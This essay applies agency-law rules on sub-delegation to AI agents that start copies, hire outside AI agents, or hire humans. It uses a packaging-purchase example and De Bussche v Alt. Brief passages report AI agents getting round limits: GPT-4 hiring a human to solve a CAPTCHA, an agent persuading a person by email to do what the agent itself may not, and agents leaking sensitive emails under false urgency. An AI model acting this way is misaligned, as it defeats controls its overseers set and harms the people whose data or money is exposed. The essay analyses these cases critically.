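# Sub-delegation rules in agency law applied to AI agents that hire other agents

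## Principals, agents, sub-agents and AI agents that hire

Agency law is the part of private law that deals with people who act for others, such as a lawyer who settles a client's claim or a broker who sells an owner's ship. It determines what the two sides owe each other and when one side's acts create rights and debts for the other. Sub-delegation occurs when the person who took on such a task hands all or part of it to someone else. Lawyers have argued about it since the Middle Ages. It now matters for software as well, because companies use AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each action. Some of these agents delegate part of their work by starting other AI agents, buying services from other companies or paying people. They can pass on money, data and login credentials along with the task.

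### Agency and authority

A car owner asks a friend to get her brakes repaired while she is abroad, and the friend agrees. They now have an agency relationship. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American case law that US judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. The owner is the principal and the friend is the agent, whether or not she pays him.

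Acting on her behalf means the friend can change her legal position. If he orders brake pads on her account, she owes the shop the price. Control means she can ring him from abroad and tell him to buy cheaper pads or leave the car alone, and he has to comply. The friend is also a fiduciary, someone who must put her interests before his own in this matter, so he may not pocket a commission from the parts shop or borrow the car for a delivery job.

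DeMott and Tan point out in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* that not everyone who provides a service is an agent in law. A garage that repairs brakes for a fixed price, for example, is usually just a supplier. They also note that business people and academics use "agent" for things the legal definition does not necessarily cover. Software is the obvious example today, because an agent in law is a person or an organisation with legal capacity, and an AI system is neither. It therefore helps to keep "AI agent" for the software and "agent" alone for the legal role.

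The friend has actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believes the owner wants him to do, based on what she has said and done, even if nobody mentioned that specific step. Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school teaching texts, gives the example of a brake job. The person doing it needs no separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket, but could hardly open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts falls between these two, and is normally authorized because actual authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's purpose.

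Apparent authority protects the outsider. Suppose the owner tells the parts shop that her friend buys for her, but privately tells him to spend no more than $200. He orders $300 worth of parts. He had no actual authority to spend that much, but the owner owes the full $300 because what she told the shop led it to reasonably believe that he did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority rests on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the outsider's, and that in both cases the belief must come from the principal's conduct. An agent ordinarily cannot create apparent authority by his own assurances. If the shop had never heard from the owner, the friend's word alone would not have made her liable for the extra $100.

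### The rule against passing the task on

Now suppose the friend runs out of time and gives the car keys and the account number to a cousin whom the owner has never met. This goes against an old Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". Duff and Whiteside (1929), in *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, collect the classic statements of the reason. The American jurist James Kent wrote in 1827 that a principal employs an agent because of an opinion of that person's skill and integrity, and the agent therefore has "no right to turn his principal over to another, of whom he knows nothing". Joseph Story added in 1839 that a principal who does know the newcomer might still not have picked him for this purpose. The cousin may well be the better mechanic, but the owner relied on her friend's judgment and has had no chance to assess the cousin's.

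Duff and Whiteside traced the maxim to medieval commentators on Roman and church law, who wrote that a judge with delegated jurisdiction could not pass it to someone else. The English judge Edward Coke applied the idea to the court of exchequer, probably relying on a printed edition of Bracton, the medieval treatise on English law. In that edition, a sixteenth-century printer had put *non* where the good manuscripts have *nec*. With *nec*, the passage contains no such ban. A 1753 book of maxims later helped to spread the phrase. Jeremy Bentham joked that it succeeded because *-atus* chimes with *-are*, and pointed out that a traveller's affairs can be ruined when an accident removes the one manager he chose.

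Willis (1943), in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, describes the maxim as derived from the law of principal and agent, although older evidence suggests that it applied to judges first. His main subject is the powers that statutes give to ministers and councils, where the maxim also applies. He treats it as a rebuttable presumption about what the grantor of a power intended. The presumption is easily rebutted in government, because everyone knows that a minister's staff will do the work. It is strong where a principal appoints an agent, because the principal normally chose that particular person.

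A principal can therefore permit sub-delegation that the maxim would otherwise rule out. A sub-agent is someone an agent appoints to do what the agent had agreed to do for the principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. The American Law Institute allows an agent to appoint a sub-agent only if the agent has actual or apparent authority to do so.

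### How AI agents hire

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, extends the maxim's question to software by asking when an AI agent may appoint another and whether it may appoint a human being. The answer probably depends on the kind of hire, and AI agents make at least three kinds.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI agent starts a copy of itself or a helper inside the same system. It divides its goal into parts and calls the underlying model again through a programming interface to create a new instance for each part. Kolt's example is AutoGPT, an early program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which could start further AI agents but needed its user's consent for certain actions. By 2026 the arrangement had become common. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes current systems in which an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides up the work, passes tasks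 to specialised helpers, mostly along routes the developers fixed in advance. No other company need be involved, although a helper may receive the same files and credentials as the AI agent that started it.

An AI agent can also hire an agent run by another company. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a choice based on cost and confidence. The agent can do the job itself, give it to a helper whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent with which it has an established record, or try an unfamiliar one. Payment records are the best available evidence of this outside trade, but they give a poor view of it. Under x402, the most widely deployed payment protocol for AI agents, a program requests a paid item from a website, the site replies with its terms, and the program signs a transfer of digital dollars, which an intermediary records on a blockchain. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How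 Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million such payments on one blockchain, Base, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, totaling $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each.

Most of that traffic was not trade between strangers. Ling and colleagues classed 21 per cent of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet was paying itself or the money was moving in a closed loop, and a further 64 per cent passed between wallets that they could link to one another. By value, at most $20.3 million was not provably manufactured, and they could trace only about $188,000 to a service named in the protocol's catalogue. Even the genuine payments mostly buy data, software access or computing power, and the record does not show whether the recipient was an AI agent or an ordinary server. It shows that a program can pay an outside service by itself, but not how often one AI agent hires another.

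RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire humans, attracted press attention in 2026. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), software can use the site through a programming interface or a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The software can search for workers by skill, location and rate and then book one, and the site releases the payment from escrow when the worker has finished. On 20 February 2026 the public listing held 303 tasks, while the homepage advertised 12,049. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what AI agents can do, reports that 99 of the 303 tasks (32.7 per cent) were submitted through an interface for software. The same review lists physical presence, access that depends on a person's identity, and social influence as things an AI agent can buy in this way.

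A later count found a lower share. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. It found 72 (9 per cent) whose requester was labelled an agent or bot, and 676 whose requester was labelled human. The two counts measure different things, and neither shows who decided to hire, because a person can post a task through a programming interface with a short script, and the labels come from users or the platform. The 72 listings also shared only 20 display names. More than half of the 779 listings were already marked "cancelled", and none proves that anyone did any work or was paid. AI agents do seem to be advertising for human workers, but in small numbers.

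### The packaging example

The packaging example, an invented case, combines copies and outside hires in one chain. A firm gives its AI purchasing agent, A, $10,000 to order packaging. A starts three copies of itself to seek quotes from suppliers. It also hires B, an AI design agent that another company runs, for $3,000, and B pays $1,000 of that to D, an AI agent that a third company runs. The firm is A's deployer, the company that puts the AI agent to work, and the principal for whom the packaging is meant. The hand-offs from the firm to whoever finally acts form a delegation chain. "Downstream agent" is a neutral term for any AI agent or person further down the chain, whatever its legal status. The three copies, B and D are the five downstream agents here, and the firm chose none of them.

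Merchants used chains of agents and sub-agents long before software existed. In 1868 an English shipowner named De Bussche consigned a steamer to Gilman and Co., a trading firm in China, to be sold for at least 90,000 dollars. With De Bussche's approval, the firm engaged a merchant in Japan, Alt, to find a buyer there. Alt bought the ship himself for 90,000 dollars and resold it to a Japanese prince for 160,000. In 1878 the English Court of Appeal, in *De Bussche v Alt*, ordered Alt to account to De Bussche for the profit.

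The packaging firm can lose what De Bussche had lost in the meantime, including custody, the actual holding of the property. The steamer was in Japan, and the prince's money went to Alt. In the packaging example, $3,000 has gone to B's company and $1,000 of it has moved on to D's. A may also have sent product drawings or a password with the order.

Information was lost in both directions. De Bussche learned of Alt's purchase only in June 1869, after the resale. He had written to Gilman and Co. that he would allow a buyer some credit, but Alt maintained that this never reached him and that his instructions were to take cash only. The court accepted Alt's account. Likewise, the firm may never learn that D exists, and D has to work from whatever B passed on. Tomašev and colleagues see a particular danger with AI agents, which tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter.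 A slight misreading of what the firm wanted can then pass from A to B and from B to D without any of them questioning it.

Control is the power to give instructions and to end the work, but it is of little use to a principal who does not know what there is to stop. De Bussche could have forbidden Alt to buy the ship if he had heard of the plan in time. The packaging firm can shut A down immediately, but B and D run on other companies' machines. Unless someone tells them to stop, they will keep working and spending on an order the firm no longer wants.

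## Working out who stands behind each link

An AI agent cannot own money or owe a debt, even when it appears to make a deal with another agent it hires. Anyone who wants to enforce a promise in the chain, or to get money back, has to find the people, companies or public bodies behind the software. There are often fewer of them than there are AI agents.

### Software as an instrument

Only a person can be a principal or an agent. Section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that a company is a person because company law gives it rights and duties, but a dog is not, however clever. The Institute's comment on § 1.04 also excludes computer programs, which it describes as "instrumentalities of the persons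 who use them".

The Institute limited that classification with the words "at present", and Powell bases a minority view on them. Powell thinks the Institute had in mind programs that merely follow their internal instructions. Newer systems plan and cope with events nobody foresaw, so Powell would recognise them as persons for the purposes of agency. No legal system has done so yet. The main reason for caution, given in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), is that legal duties depend on consequences for breaking them, and an AI system has no liberty to lose and no assets of its own.

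Contract statutes cover automated bargains without making software a legal person. The American model is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts independently. Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's version, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The parties are the people or companies using the programs. Section 14 therefore defeats the objection that no human mind was involved, but it does not settle which of several companies was using a program or whether the program kept to its instructions.

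The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) explained in a working paper that an AI system's output may be hard to trace to the will of a particular party. It responded to this worry in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which covers any computer system that can act without a human reviewing or intervening, including systems that do not always respond in the same way. Article 7 bases attribution on use of the system rather than on will. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing an action, and if they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Article 8 covers unexpected actions. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but businesses can agree on similar rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and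 Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for such contracts, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

In the few cases decided so far, courts and tribunals have held companies responsible for their automated systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), as Blycha and colleagues recount, the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own misstatements. The Canadian tribunal called this submission "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a company to the results of its trading algorithm, although no human had foreseen the particular trades. Even so, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in November 2026 that it was unclear whether and when an AI agent's actions would bind its user or the business deploying it. The doubt is probably greatest when an AI agent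 has gone beyond its instructions.

### The persons behind each kind of hire

An AI agent that starts a copy of itself adds no person to the chain. The copy is another instrument of the same deployer, so any order it places is the deployer's order. The same is true of a specialised helper inside the system, even one that runs on another company's model. That company has supplied a tool and is not a party to the orders, just as a van maker is not a party to a courier's deliveries. Blycha and colleagues contrast copies with subsidiaries. A corporation must register a subsidiary, which creates a new legal person with its own directors. An AI agent can start copies without registering anything, and the person responsible for them may not know they exist.

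Hiring another company's AI agent brings in a second person, the company that deploys it. Identifying that company can take some work. Blycha and colleagues imagine a bank's payments agent, Alice, settling a payment with Bob, the treasury agent of a corporate customer. Their access credentials prove that each program may connect to the other's system and what it may do there, but not which company answers for the program or what that company authorised. For that, one has to look at the terms of service, the invoice and the name on the receiving account.

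The next step is to decide whether the company has agreed to act as a supplier, selling what it offers to any customer; a contractor, doing commissioned work in its own way; or the customer's agent. Kolt quotes the American Law Institute's warning that these roles are often unclear, and that the same actor can move from one to another during a single dealing. The company's role therefore has to be worked out for the specific task, and a general description of its business is not enough.

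Some facts show the relationship better than the label in the contract does. A design company that deals with printers in the customer's name, takes instructions as the work proceeds and returns unspent money looks like an agent. If it quotes a fixed price, chooses its own methods and keeps whatever it does not spend, it looks like a contractor. This is so whether a human or a program does the work. Software cannot itself be an agent in law, but the company that runs it can. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as an employer's agent.

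A party hired through an AI agent can be a sub-agent only if an agent in law appointed it. Suppose a purchasing consultancy agrees to buy packaging for a client, and the consultancy's AI agent engages a design company to negotiate with printers for that client. The consultancy is the appointing agent, and the design company may well be its sub-agent. If the client deploys the same AI agent itself, no agent in law appointed the design company. The client has hired it directly, with software as the instrument, and any agency relationship is between the client and the design company.

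A hired human is a legal person who can make a contract, refuse a task or become an agent by agreeing to represent someone. Most small jobs do not make the worker an agent. A worker who photographs a shop window for $20 has sold a service, whereas one who signs a lease for the deployer is acting as an agent. The worker may not know who the deployer is, which Riedl and Desai call the disclosure problem in *AI Agents and the Law*. Outsiders need to know about the principal to decide whether to do business, but computer science has mostly modelled only the user and the AI agent.

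### The dispute over borrowing agency law

Once the persons are identified, what they owe one another still has to be worked out, and scholars disagree about how much agency law can help. A variation on the packaging example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the company that developed A takes a referral fee from B's company and has set A up to prefer B. The firm doesn't know this, and a cheaper designer was available.

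The simplest approach is to attribute everything A does to the firm and drop the analogy with human agents. B's company then has a contract with the firm, and the firm can pursue A's developer over the referral fee under whatever contract or product law applies. This protects outsiders, who cannot see what the firm told A. It also stops a deployer from disowning its software's worst mistakes, which it might do if the software counted as an agent, because a principal is generally not bound by acts outside an agent's actual or apparent authority. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, adds that liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on control, so treating programs as agents would reward operators for leaving them uncontrolled.

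*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) supports part of this approach. It compares an AI agent that visits websites for a user to a browser, because the agent gains nothing for itself from what it reads. But the paper also treats the user as a principal, and treats it as a wrong for the agent to collect training data for its developer on the side. The browser comparison is weakest when the developer stands to gain, as in the packaging example, where A has no use for a referral fee but its developer does.

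Kolt prefers to use agency law as an "analytic lens" rather than apply it directly to AI agents. He uses its questions about information, authority, loyalty and delegation to work out how developers should build the agents and when people should answer for them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, similarly use its rules to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. Programming interfaces can serve some of the purposes for AI agents that penalties serve for humans. For instance, an ordering interface that rejects anything above $10,000 enforces that limit whether or not the AI agent understands its budget.

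Loyalty is harder to build in. Riedl and Desai argue that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as developers commonly do, does not ensure loyalty. In their example, a user wants an item for under $500, and the AI agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Under this approach, A's developer should have built A to put the firm's interests first and to disclose the fee. But a design standard binds nobody until a statute, a contract or a court adopts it. Kolt himself doubts that the usual rewards and penalties will work on software, which money does not necessarily influence.

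Blycha and colleagues write that the maxim against sub-delegation does not govern an AI agent that creates another, because an AI agent is not an agent in law. But they say the maxim's rationale "may apply with greater force", since an AI agent can create others at machine speed and in numbers no principal could review. They would have the deployer state in advance whether and how far the AI agent may delegate. In the packaging example, they would ask whether the firm had ever agreed to A hiring an outside designer, with or without a referral fee.

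Blycha and colleagues' argument from numbers is persuasive for copies, which can multiply before anyone notices. Kent's older reason, that a principal should not be turned over to a stranger, hardly applies to a copy of A, because the firm has already chosen to rely on A, but it applies fully to B and D. The argument from numbers also supports the registration system for AI agents that Blycha and colleagues propose, but a firm could act on it without that system, using a one-page written instruction.

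The last group of writers thinks that the picture of one principal and one agent leaves out people who matter. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent and largely hidden, though incomplete, influence on an AI agent that is supposedly acting for its user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a developer can use instructions and tool connections that the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. A's developer has done much the same with B. Lee would keep agency law but rebuild its existing tools, such as the duty of loyalty, to take account of developers.

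Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe how several companies affect what an AI agent does. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds the application around it, and others supply the tools it calls. The user cannot inspect or change most of their choices. The user also lacks privity with most of these companies, meaning there is no direct contract on which one could sue the other. The paper cites tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Outsiders can interfere too. In another study the paper cites, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.

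A developer that merely trained A to write clear English should not count as a principal of any sort. Employers and professional schools also shape human agents without becoming the client's principal or agent, because their influence does not include instructions about the task and so is not control in the legal sense. This comparison is much weaker where the developer steers a particular purchase and profits from it, as with the referral fee. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that complete loyalty to the user would also be unsafe, because an AI agent would then ignore its developer's safety limits whenever a user asked.

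These positions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. A firm can accept that it is bound to B's company and still insist that A should have been loyal and needed permission to hire. The positions conflict on whether a deployer may ever disown an act because its AI agent exceeded its instructions, and on whether developers and hosts should owe duties directly to the user.

The disagreement about developers and hosts matters more with each link in a chain. If A, B and D each have a separate deployer, model trainer, host and application developer, twelve companies have some influence on the result. The same company may also have trained the models for both A and B, which puts it on both sides of the bargain. A human agent who served both sides would need the informed consent of each.

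The most workable approach is probably to bind the deployer to its AI agent's dealings with outsiders who had no reason to suspect a problem, and to apply agency rules to relations within the chain. Developers and hosts should also be responsible where they steered or profited from the particular transaction. Courts have not adopted this approach as a general rule.

### The persons behind A, B and D

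A and its three copies are all instruments of the firm. When a copy asks a supplier for a quote, the request is the firm's, and the firm cannot answer a complaint by blaming the copy. A's developer is relevant only if something like the referral fee involves it.

B's company is the first new legal person in the chain. The firm hired it through A, so it is not A's sub-agent. If it promised a finished design for $3,000 and may keep whatever it doesn't spend, it is a contractor. If it agreed to spend the $3,000 on the firm's behalf, choosing printers and placing orders in the firm's name, it is the firm's agent and owes the firm loyalty.

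B's company brought in D's company, so the legal position of D's company depends on whether B's company is the firm's contractor or its agent. If B's company is a contractor, D's company is its supplier and ordinarily has no legal relation with the firm. If B's company is an agent and has passed on part of the firm's task, such as negotiating with printers, D's company may be a sub-agent, which would owe duties to both the firm and B's company.

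## Deciding whether the agent may appoint another

If B's company is the firm's agent, it needed the firm's authority before it could make D's company a sub-agent. Agency law bans sub-delegation unless an exception applies. Lawyers developed this test for people and companies, so it applies directly when B's company brings in D's, and when the purchasing consultancy uses its AI agent to hire others for a client. When the firm's own software hires B, the test applies only by analogy, but it is a good guide to what the firm has allowed A to do.

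### The rule and its exceptions

Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement defines a sub-agent and requires the appointing agent to have actual or apparent authority. Kolt takes two grounds for the appointment from the official comment. The first is that the agent reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. If the car owner had told her friend to ask his cousin whenever the friend was busy, the friend could have relied on her consent. The second is an emergency in which the agent cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. If the car had stalled in a flooding street while the owner was on a plane, the friend could have handed it to a stranger with a tow truck.

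Section 2349 of the California Civil Code allows an agent to delegate in only four cases: when the act is purely mechanical, when the agent cannot lawfully perform it but the sub-agent can, when local usage allows delegation, and when the principal has specially authorised it. Emergency is not one of these cases. The principal can rule out all four by forbidding delegation.

Section 190 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872 bars an agent from employing someone else to do what the agent promised to do personally, unless the ordinary custom of trade permits a sub-agent or the nature of the agency requires one. It therefore matters whether the agent offered its own skill or only promised to get something done.

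The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules that businesses can adopt for cross-border deals, are more permissive. Article 2.2.8 gives an agent implied authority to appoint a sub-agent for acts that it is not reasonable to expect the agent to perform itself. For example, an agent in Mumbai could travel to Chennai to inspect goods, so the nature of the job does not strictly require a sub-agent, but expecting the agent to make the trip for a ten-minute inspection may be unreasonable. The North Carolina Supreme Court took a similar view in *Planters' & Farmers' National Bank v. First National Bank* (1876), a dispute over a bank's right to delegate the collection of a payment. It reasoned that a principal can implicitly give an agent the power to appoint a substitute by choosing the agent for business that it "obviously or reasonably" cannot do without one.

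The UNIDROIT rule suits AI agents best when a task requires a body. A software purchasing agent cannot feel whether a box is sturdy, so it is reasonable for it to pay someone to check. The rule is less helpful for work done on a screen, and its scope will shrink as AI agents improve, because a newer agent may be able to do design work that last year's agent had to hire a designer for.

### The letter in *De Bussche v Alt*

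Gilman and Co. appointed Alt to sell De Bussche's steamer, the *Columbine*, under a permission given in a business letter. According to the Court of Appeal, De Bussche had mortgaged the ship to John Willis and Son, London merchants who were pressing for repayment. On 3 July 1868 the merchants wrote to Gilman and Co. that the ship might have to go to Shanghai, Nagasaki or Yokohama to find a buyer. They understood that Gilman and Co. had no office at Nagasaki, but had no doubt the firm could "appoint some good agent to do the business" there. They also warned the firm to choose carefully, because De Bussche would look to John Willis and Son for the proceeds.

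Alt, a partner in an English merchant house in Japan, heard about the ship and offered to sell it. De Bussche had also learned that Alt's house could sell such steamers, and he told Gilman and Co. this. After Gilman and Co. appointed Alt, De Bussche corresponded with Alt's manager at Nagasaki about the sale.

Alt already had a buyer in mind, a Japanese prince who owed him money and wanted a steamer. On 24 February 1869 they signed an agreement for the *Columbine* at 160,000 dollars, with 75,000 in cash and the rest in two instalments. That day the prince also promised, in return for the sale, to pay off his old debts to Alt. Alt had meanwhile written to Gilman and Co. that cash buyers were hard to find and suggested buying the ship himself. The firm seemed willing as long as De Bussche received his 90,000 dollars, but the court found no definite arrangement until after 18 March. Alt kept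 the difference between the two prices. He maintained that the February agreement was only provisional, but if it was not, he had agreed to resell the ship before he agreed to buy it.

When De Bussche sued in 1873, Alt had dealt with Gilman and Co. A person whom an agent brings in ordinarily answers only to that agent, but the court treated this case as an exception. Lord Justice Thesiger, quoted in Tiffany's *Handbook of the Law of Principal and Agent* (1903), reasoned that an agent sometimes has authority both to find a replacement and to create a direct contract between that person and the principal. A court can infer this authority from the parties' conduct, the usage of the trade, the nature of the business or an unforeseen emergency. The replacement is then a substitute agent, whom the first agent selects for the principal but who works directly for the principal.

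Alt therefore owed De Bussche the same duties as if De Bussche had hired him, and had to account for the profit. Obtaining the minimum price did not entitle him to keep it, because an agent must not become the buyer without his principal's knowledge. Gilman and Co.'s willingness did not help him either, since De Bussche knew nothing of the plan. The court did not think De Bussche had lost his claim by waiting four years to sue.

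### Product terms and general instructions

A deployer might never write anything as specific as the letter to Gilman and Co. Suppose the terms of service for A, which the firm accepted when it signed up, state that the product "may use other agents and third-party services". *A Digest of the Law of Agency* (Bowstead, 1919) treats authority to delegate as implied when the principal knows, at the time of appointing the agent, that the agent intends to delegate. But a purchasing manager who accepted the terms by ticking a box may not have known that A would delegate.

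Even a manager who read the clause would probably take it to refer to a hosting company or a search tool. A's developer wrote it for every customer, and it does not mention outside designers or a price, so it is weak evidence that this firm wanted to spend $3,000 on B. A set-up screen where the firm had to specify whether A may hire contractors, and up to what amount, would produce much better evidence, because the firm would have to think about the question before answering.

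A general instruction such as "order packaging for the new product" carries some implied authority. Desai and Riedl discuss an agent who has something urgent to send and no directions about how. The agent probably has authority to use an expensive courier, since couriers are an ordinary way to send urgent items. By the same reasoning, A can pay for delivery of the boxes. A's authority to pay someone else to make choices for the firm is harder to infer.

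A broad goal makes it harder to infer whether the user authorised the agent to hire others. Kolt discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform from an investment of $100,000, which leaves the AI agent to decide which platform to use, what to sell and how to market it. One could argue that this instruction authorises almost any useful hire, but it is equally possible that the user never thought about strangers spending the money.

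A human agent who is unsure sometimes has to ask the principal. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often, but he acknowledges that too many questions defeat the purpose of delegating. Asking one question seems reasonable before a hire that would use nearly a third of the budget.

Actual authority depends partly on what the agent believed, and Kolt notes that determining what an AI agent believes is hard and controversial. A court could instead ask what a sensible human buyer would have understood from the firm's messages to A. This test requires only a record of those messages, and it prevents a developer from enlarging A's authority by training it to be overconfident. Even if A has permission to hire another agent, data protection law has its own consent rules for passing on personal data.

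### Common practice

An agent may delegate where custom allows it, even if the principal's instructions don't mention delegation. Tiffany quotes a New York judge who held that an insurance company was bound by contracts its agent's clerk had made, because everybody in the business knew that insurance agents had clerks and could not attend to every detail themselves. In Bowstead's example, a country solicitor may use a London agent for steps in a case where this is usual, but may not hand over the whole engagement and make the London agent the client's solicitor. Bowstead adds that a custom counts only if it is reasonable and consistent with the principal's instructions.

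AI agents that pass parts of a job to helpers in the same system are in a similar position to the insurance agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe many current systems as working this way, so a firm that buys one has little reason to complain when it uses a helper. The payment records that Ling and colleagues studied suggest that there is much less evidence of a custom of hiring outside AI agents.

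It also matters whose custom it is. Because the firm is a buyer of packaging, a court would probably give more weight to whether packaging buyers commonly commission outside designers than to whether most developers build AI agents that use helpers. If human buyers commission designers without checking with their employers, there is a fair case that A can too. But if A's instructions require approval before any hire, they override the custom.

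### Mechanical tasks

A ministerial act requires no judgment from the person who performs it. Tiffany explains that a principal has no reason to care who does a purely mechanical job. An agent with power to issue promissory notes must decide whether to issue one, but can then let someone else sign it. An agent who has inspected land and set the price can send someone to find a buyer and conclude the sale at that price.

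Bowstead describes four liquidators who were winding up a company and wanted one of them to accept bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay. They could authorise him to accept a particular bill once they had decided together to accept it, but not to accept bills in general, because he would then have had to decide which ones to accept.

Some older legal writing implies that every task given to software is ministerial. Kolt cites one scholar who thought bots merely do what their programmers tell them and another who compared AI agents to a typewriter or a fax machine, but he thinks these descriptions are out of date. The Restatement's treatment of programs as instruments does not support them, because it only determines who a program's acts are attributed to, and a firm that is responsible for its software's choices can still have reason to care which software makes them.

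The liquidators' distinction works well for language models. If A tells a copy to request prices from three named suppliers for 5,000 boxes of a given size, A has already made the decisions. If A tells the copy to find a good supplier and agree a price, the copy has to make them. Condensing ten quotes into one page also requires judgment, though it looks clerical, because the copy chooses what to leave out. If it omits a minimum-order clause, A could choose the wrong supplier.

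One practical test is whether somebody could check the result against the instruction without knowing more about what the firm wants. Sending the three requests passes this test, but choosing a supplier fails it. If the model makes a mistake with the requests, the problem is a lack of care rather than a lack of permission.

### Tasks that only a human may perform

California's exception for acts the agent cannot lawfully perform is fairly narrow for human agents, who can legally do most of what they take on. It could be very wide for AI agents, because the law reserves many acts for people or licensed businesses. If the firm tells A to import boxes and the law requires a licensed customs broker, the exception would let A hire one. Read literally, it might also let A hire a person whenever a rule bars A from doing a task itself.

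Kolt mentions a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A person may lawfully solve one, but hiring a person to solve it for an AI agent defeats the puzzle's purpose. He also quotes the example of an AI agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade somebody to do what the agent itself may not. The exception should cover a legal requirement that the principal would expect the agent to meet, such as the customs licence, but not the evasion of a limit that someone has placed on the agent.

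Physical tasks do not fit the exception well. A cannot collect a sample box from a warehouse, but no law forbids it from doing so. The UNIDROIT rule is a better basis for hiring someone who can.

### Emergencies

Judges have disagreed about how urgent the need must be. Tiffany describes an American case in which a railway brakeman stayed away for a week and the conductor let another man take his place. The substitute was injured on the sixth day, and the court allowed him to recover from the railway as its employee, which Tiffany thought took the idea of necessity too far. An English court was stricter in 1895. A police inspector had ordered a drunken omnibus driver to stop driving, and the driver and conductor let a volunteer drive the last quarter of a mile. The volunteer injured a pedestrian, and the appeal court found no proof that handing over the driving had been necessary.

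The best-established emergency powers belonged to ships' masters, who could be weeks away from the owners. Even so, Bowstead records that a master could borrow on the owners' credit only if the voyage required it, he could not practicably contact them, and they had no solvent agent on the spot.

An AI agent can message its deployer within seconds, so it will rarely meet these conditions. A discount that expires in ten minutes is not an emergency, because the firm loses only the chance of a bargain. If 5,000 boxes are standing in the rain at midnight, nobody at the firm answers, and A pays a local business to cover them, A's position is close to the master's. However, the firm could have avoided the problem by naming someone for A to call at night.

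### Whether a copy is a delegate

When A starts a copy of itself, it can seem odd to call this delegation, because the copy runs on the same model the firm has already chosen to rely on. An old partnership rule, which Tiffany explains, also suggests that A needs no new permission. If a principal appoints a partnership as agent, any partner may do the work, because the act of one partner is the act of the partnership. Engaging an AI system that routinely runs several copies is arguably much like appointing a partnership.

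Blycha and colleagues define "AI agent" broadly enough to include a copy that an AI agent makes of itself and a system of several AI agents working together. Under that definition, each of the three copies is an AI agent, and A and its copies together can also be one. The definition suits their purpose of registering software, but it leaves open whether a hand-off inside the system needs permission.

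The case for treating the copy as a delegate is that it may not know what A knows. A language model works from its context, meaning the instructions, files, earlier messages and other material it has for the task. A new copy has the same training as A but only the context it receives. Suppose the firm tells A that the boxes must be safe for food and that the firm no longer deals with a certain supplier. A then tells a copy to get quotes for 5,000 boxes but leaves out both points. The copy is as capable as A, but it may ask the banned supplier for quotes on boxes the firm cannot use.

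An AI agent can start a copy of itself with only some of its instructions. No human agent can do this, so the old cases offer no exact parallel. The closest is probably a capable colleague who has read only a short note about the client. In law, neither A nor the copy is an agent, because neither is a person. In practice, the firm should treat starting a copy as a delegation if the copy will make choices that depend on the firm's wishes or can commit the firm's money. If three copies can each accept an offer, for example, the firm could end up with three orders of boxes.

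The argument from sameness also weakens if A changes the model. Kolt quotes research suggesting that an AI agent might train, fine-tune or program another one. Further training may make a fine-tuned model behave differently from A. The firm has had no chance to judge that model, which was Kent's objection to the human stranger.

### What follows from an unauthorised hire

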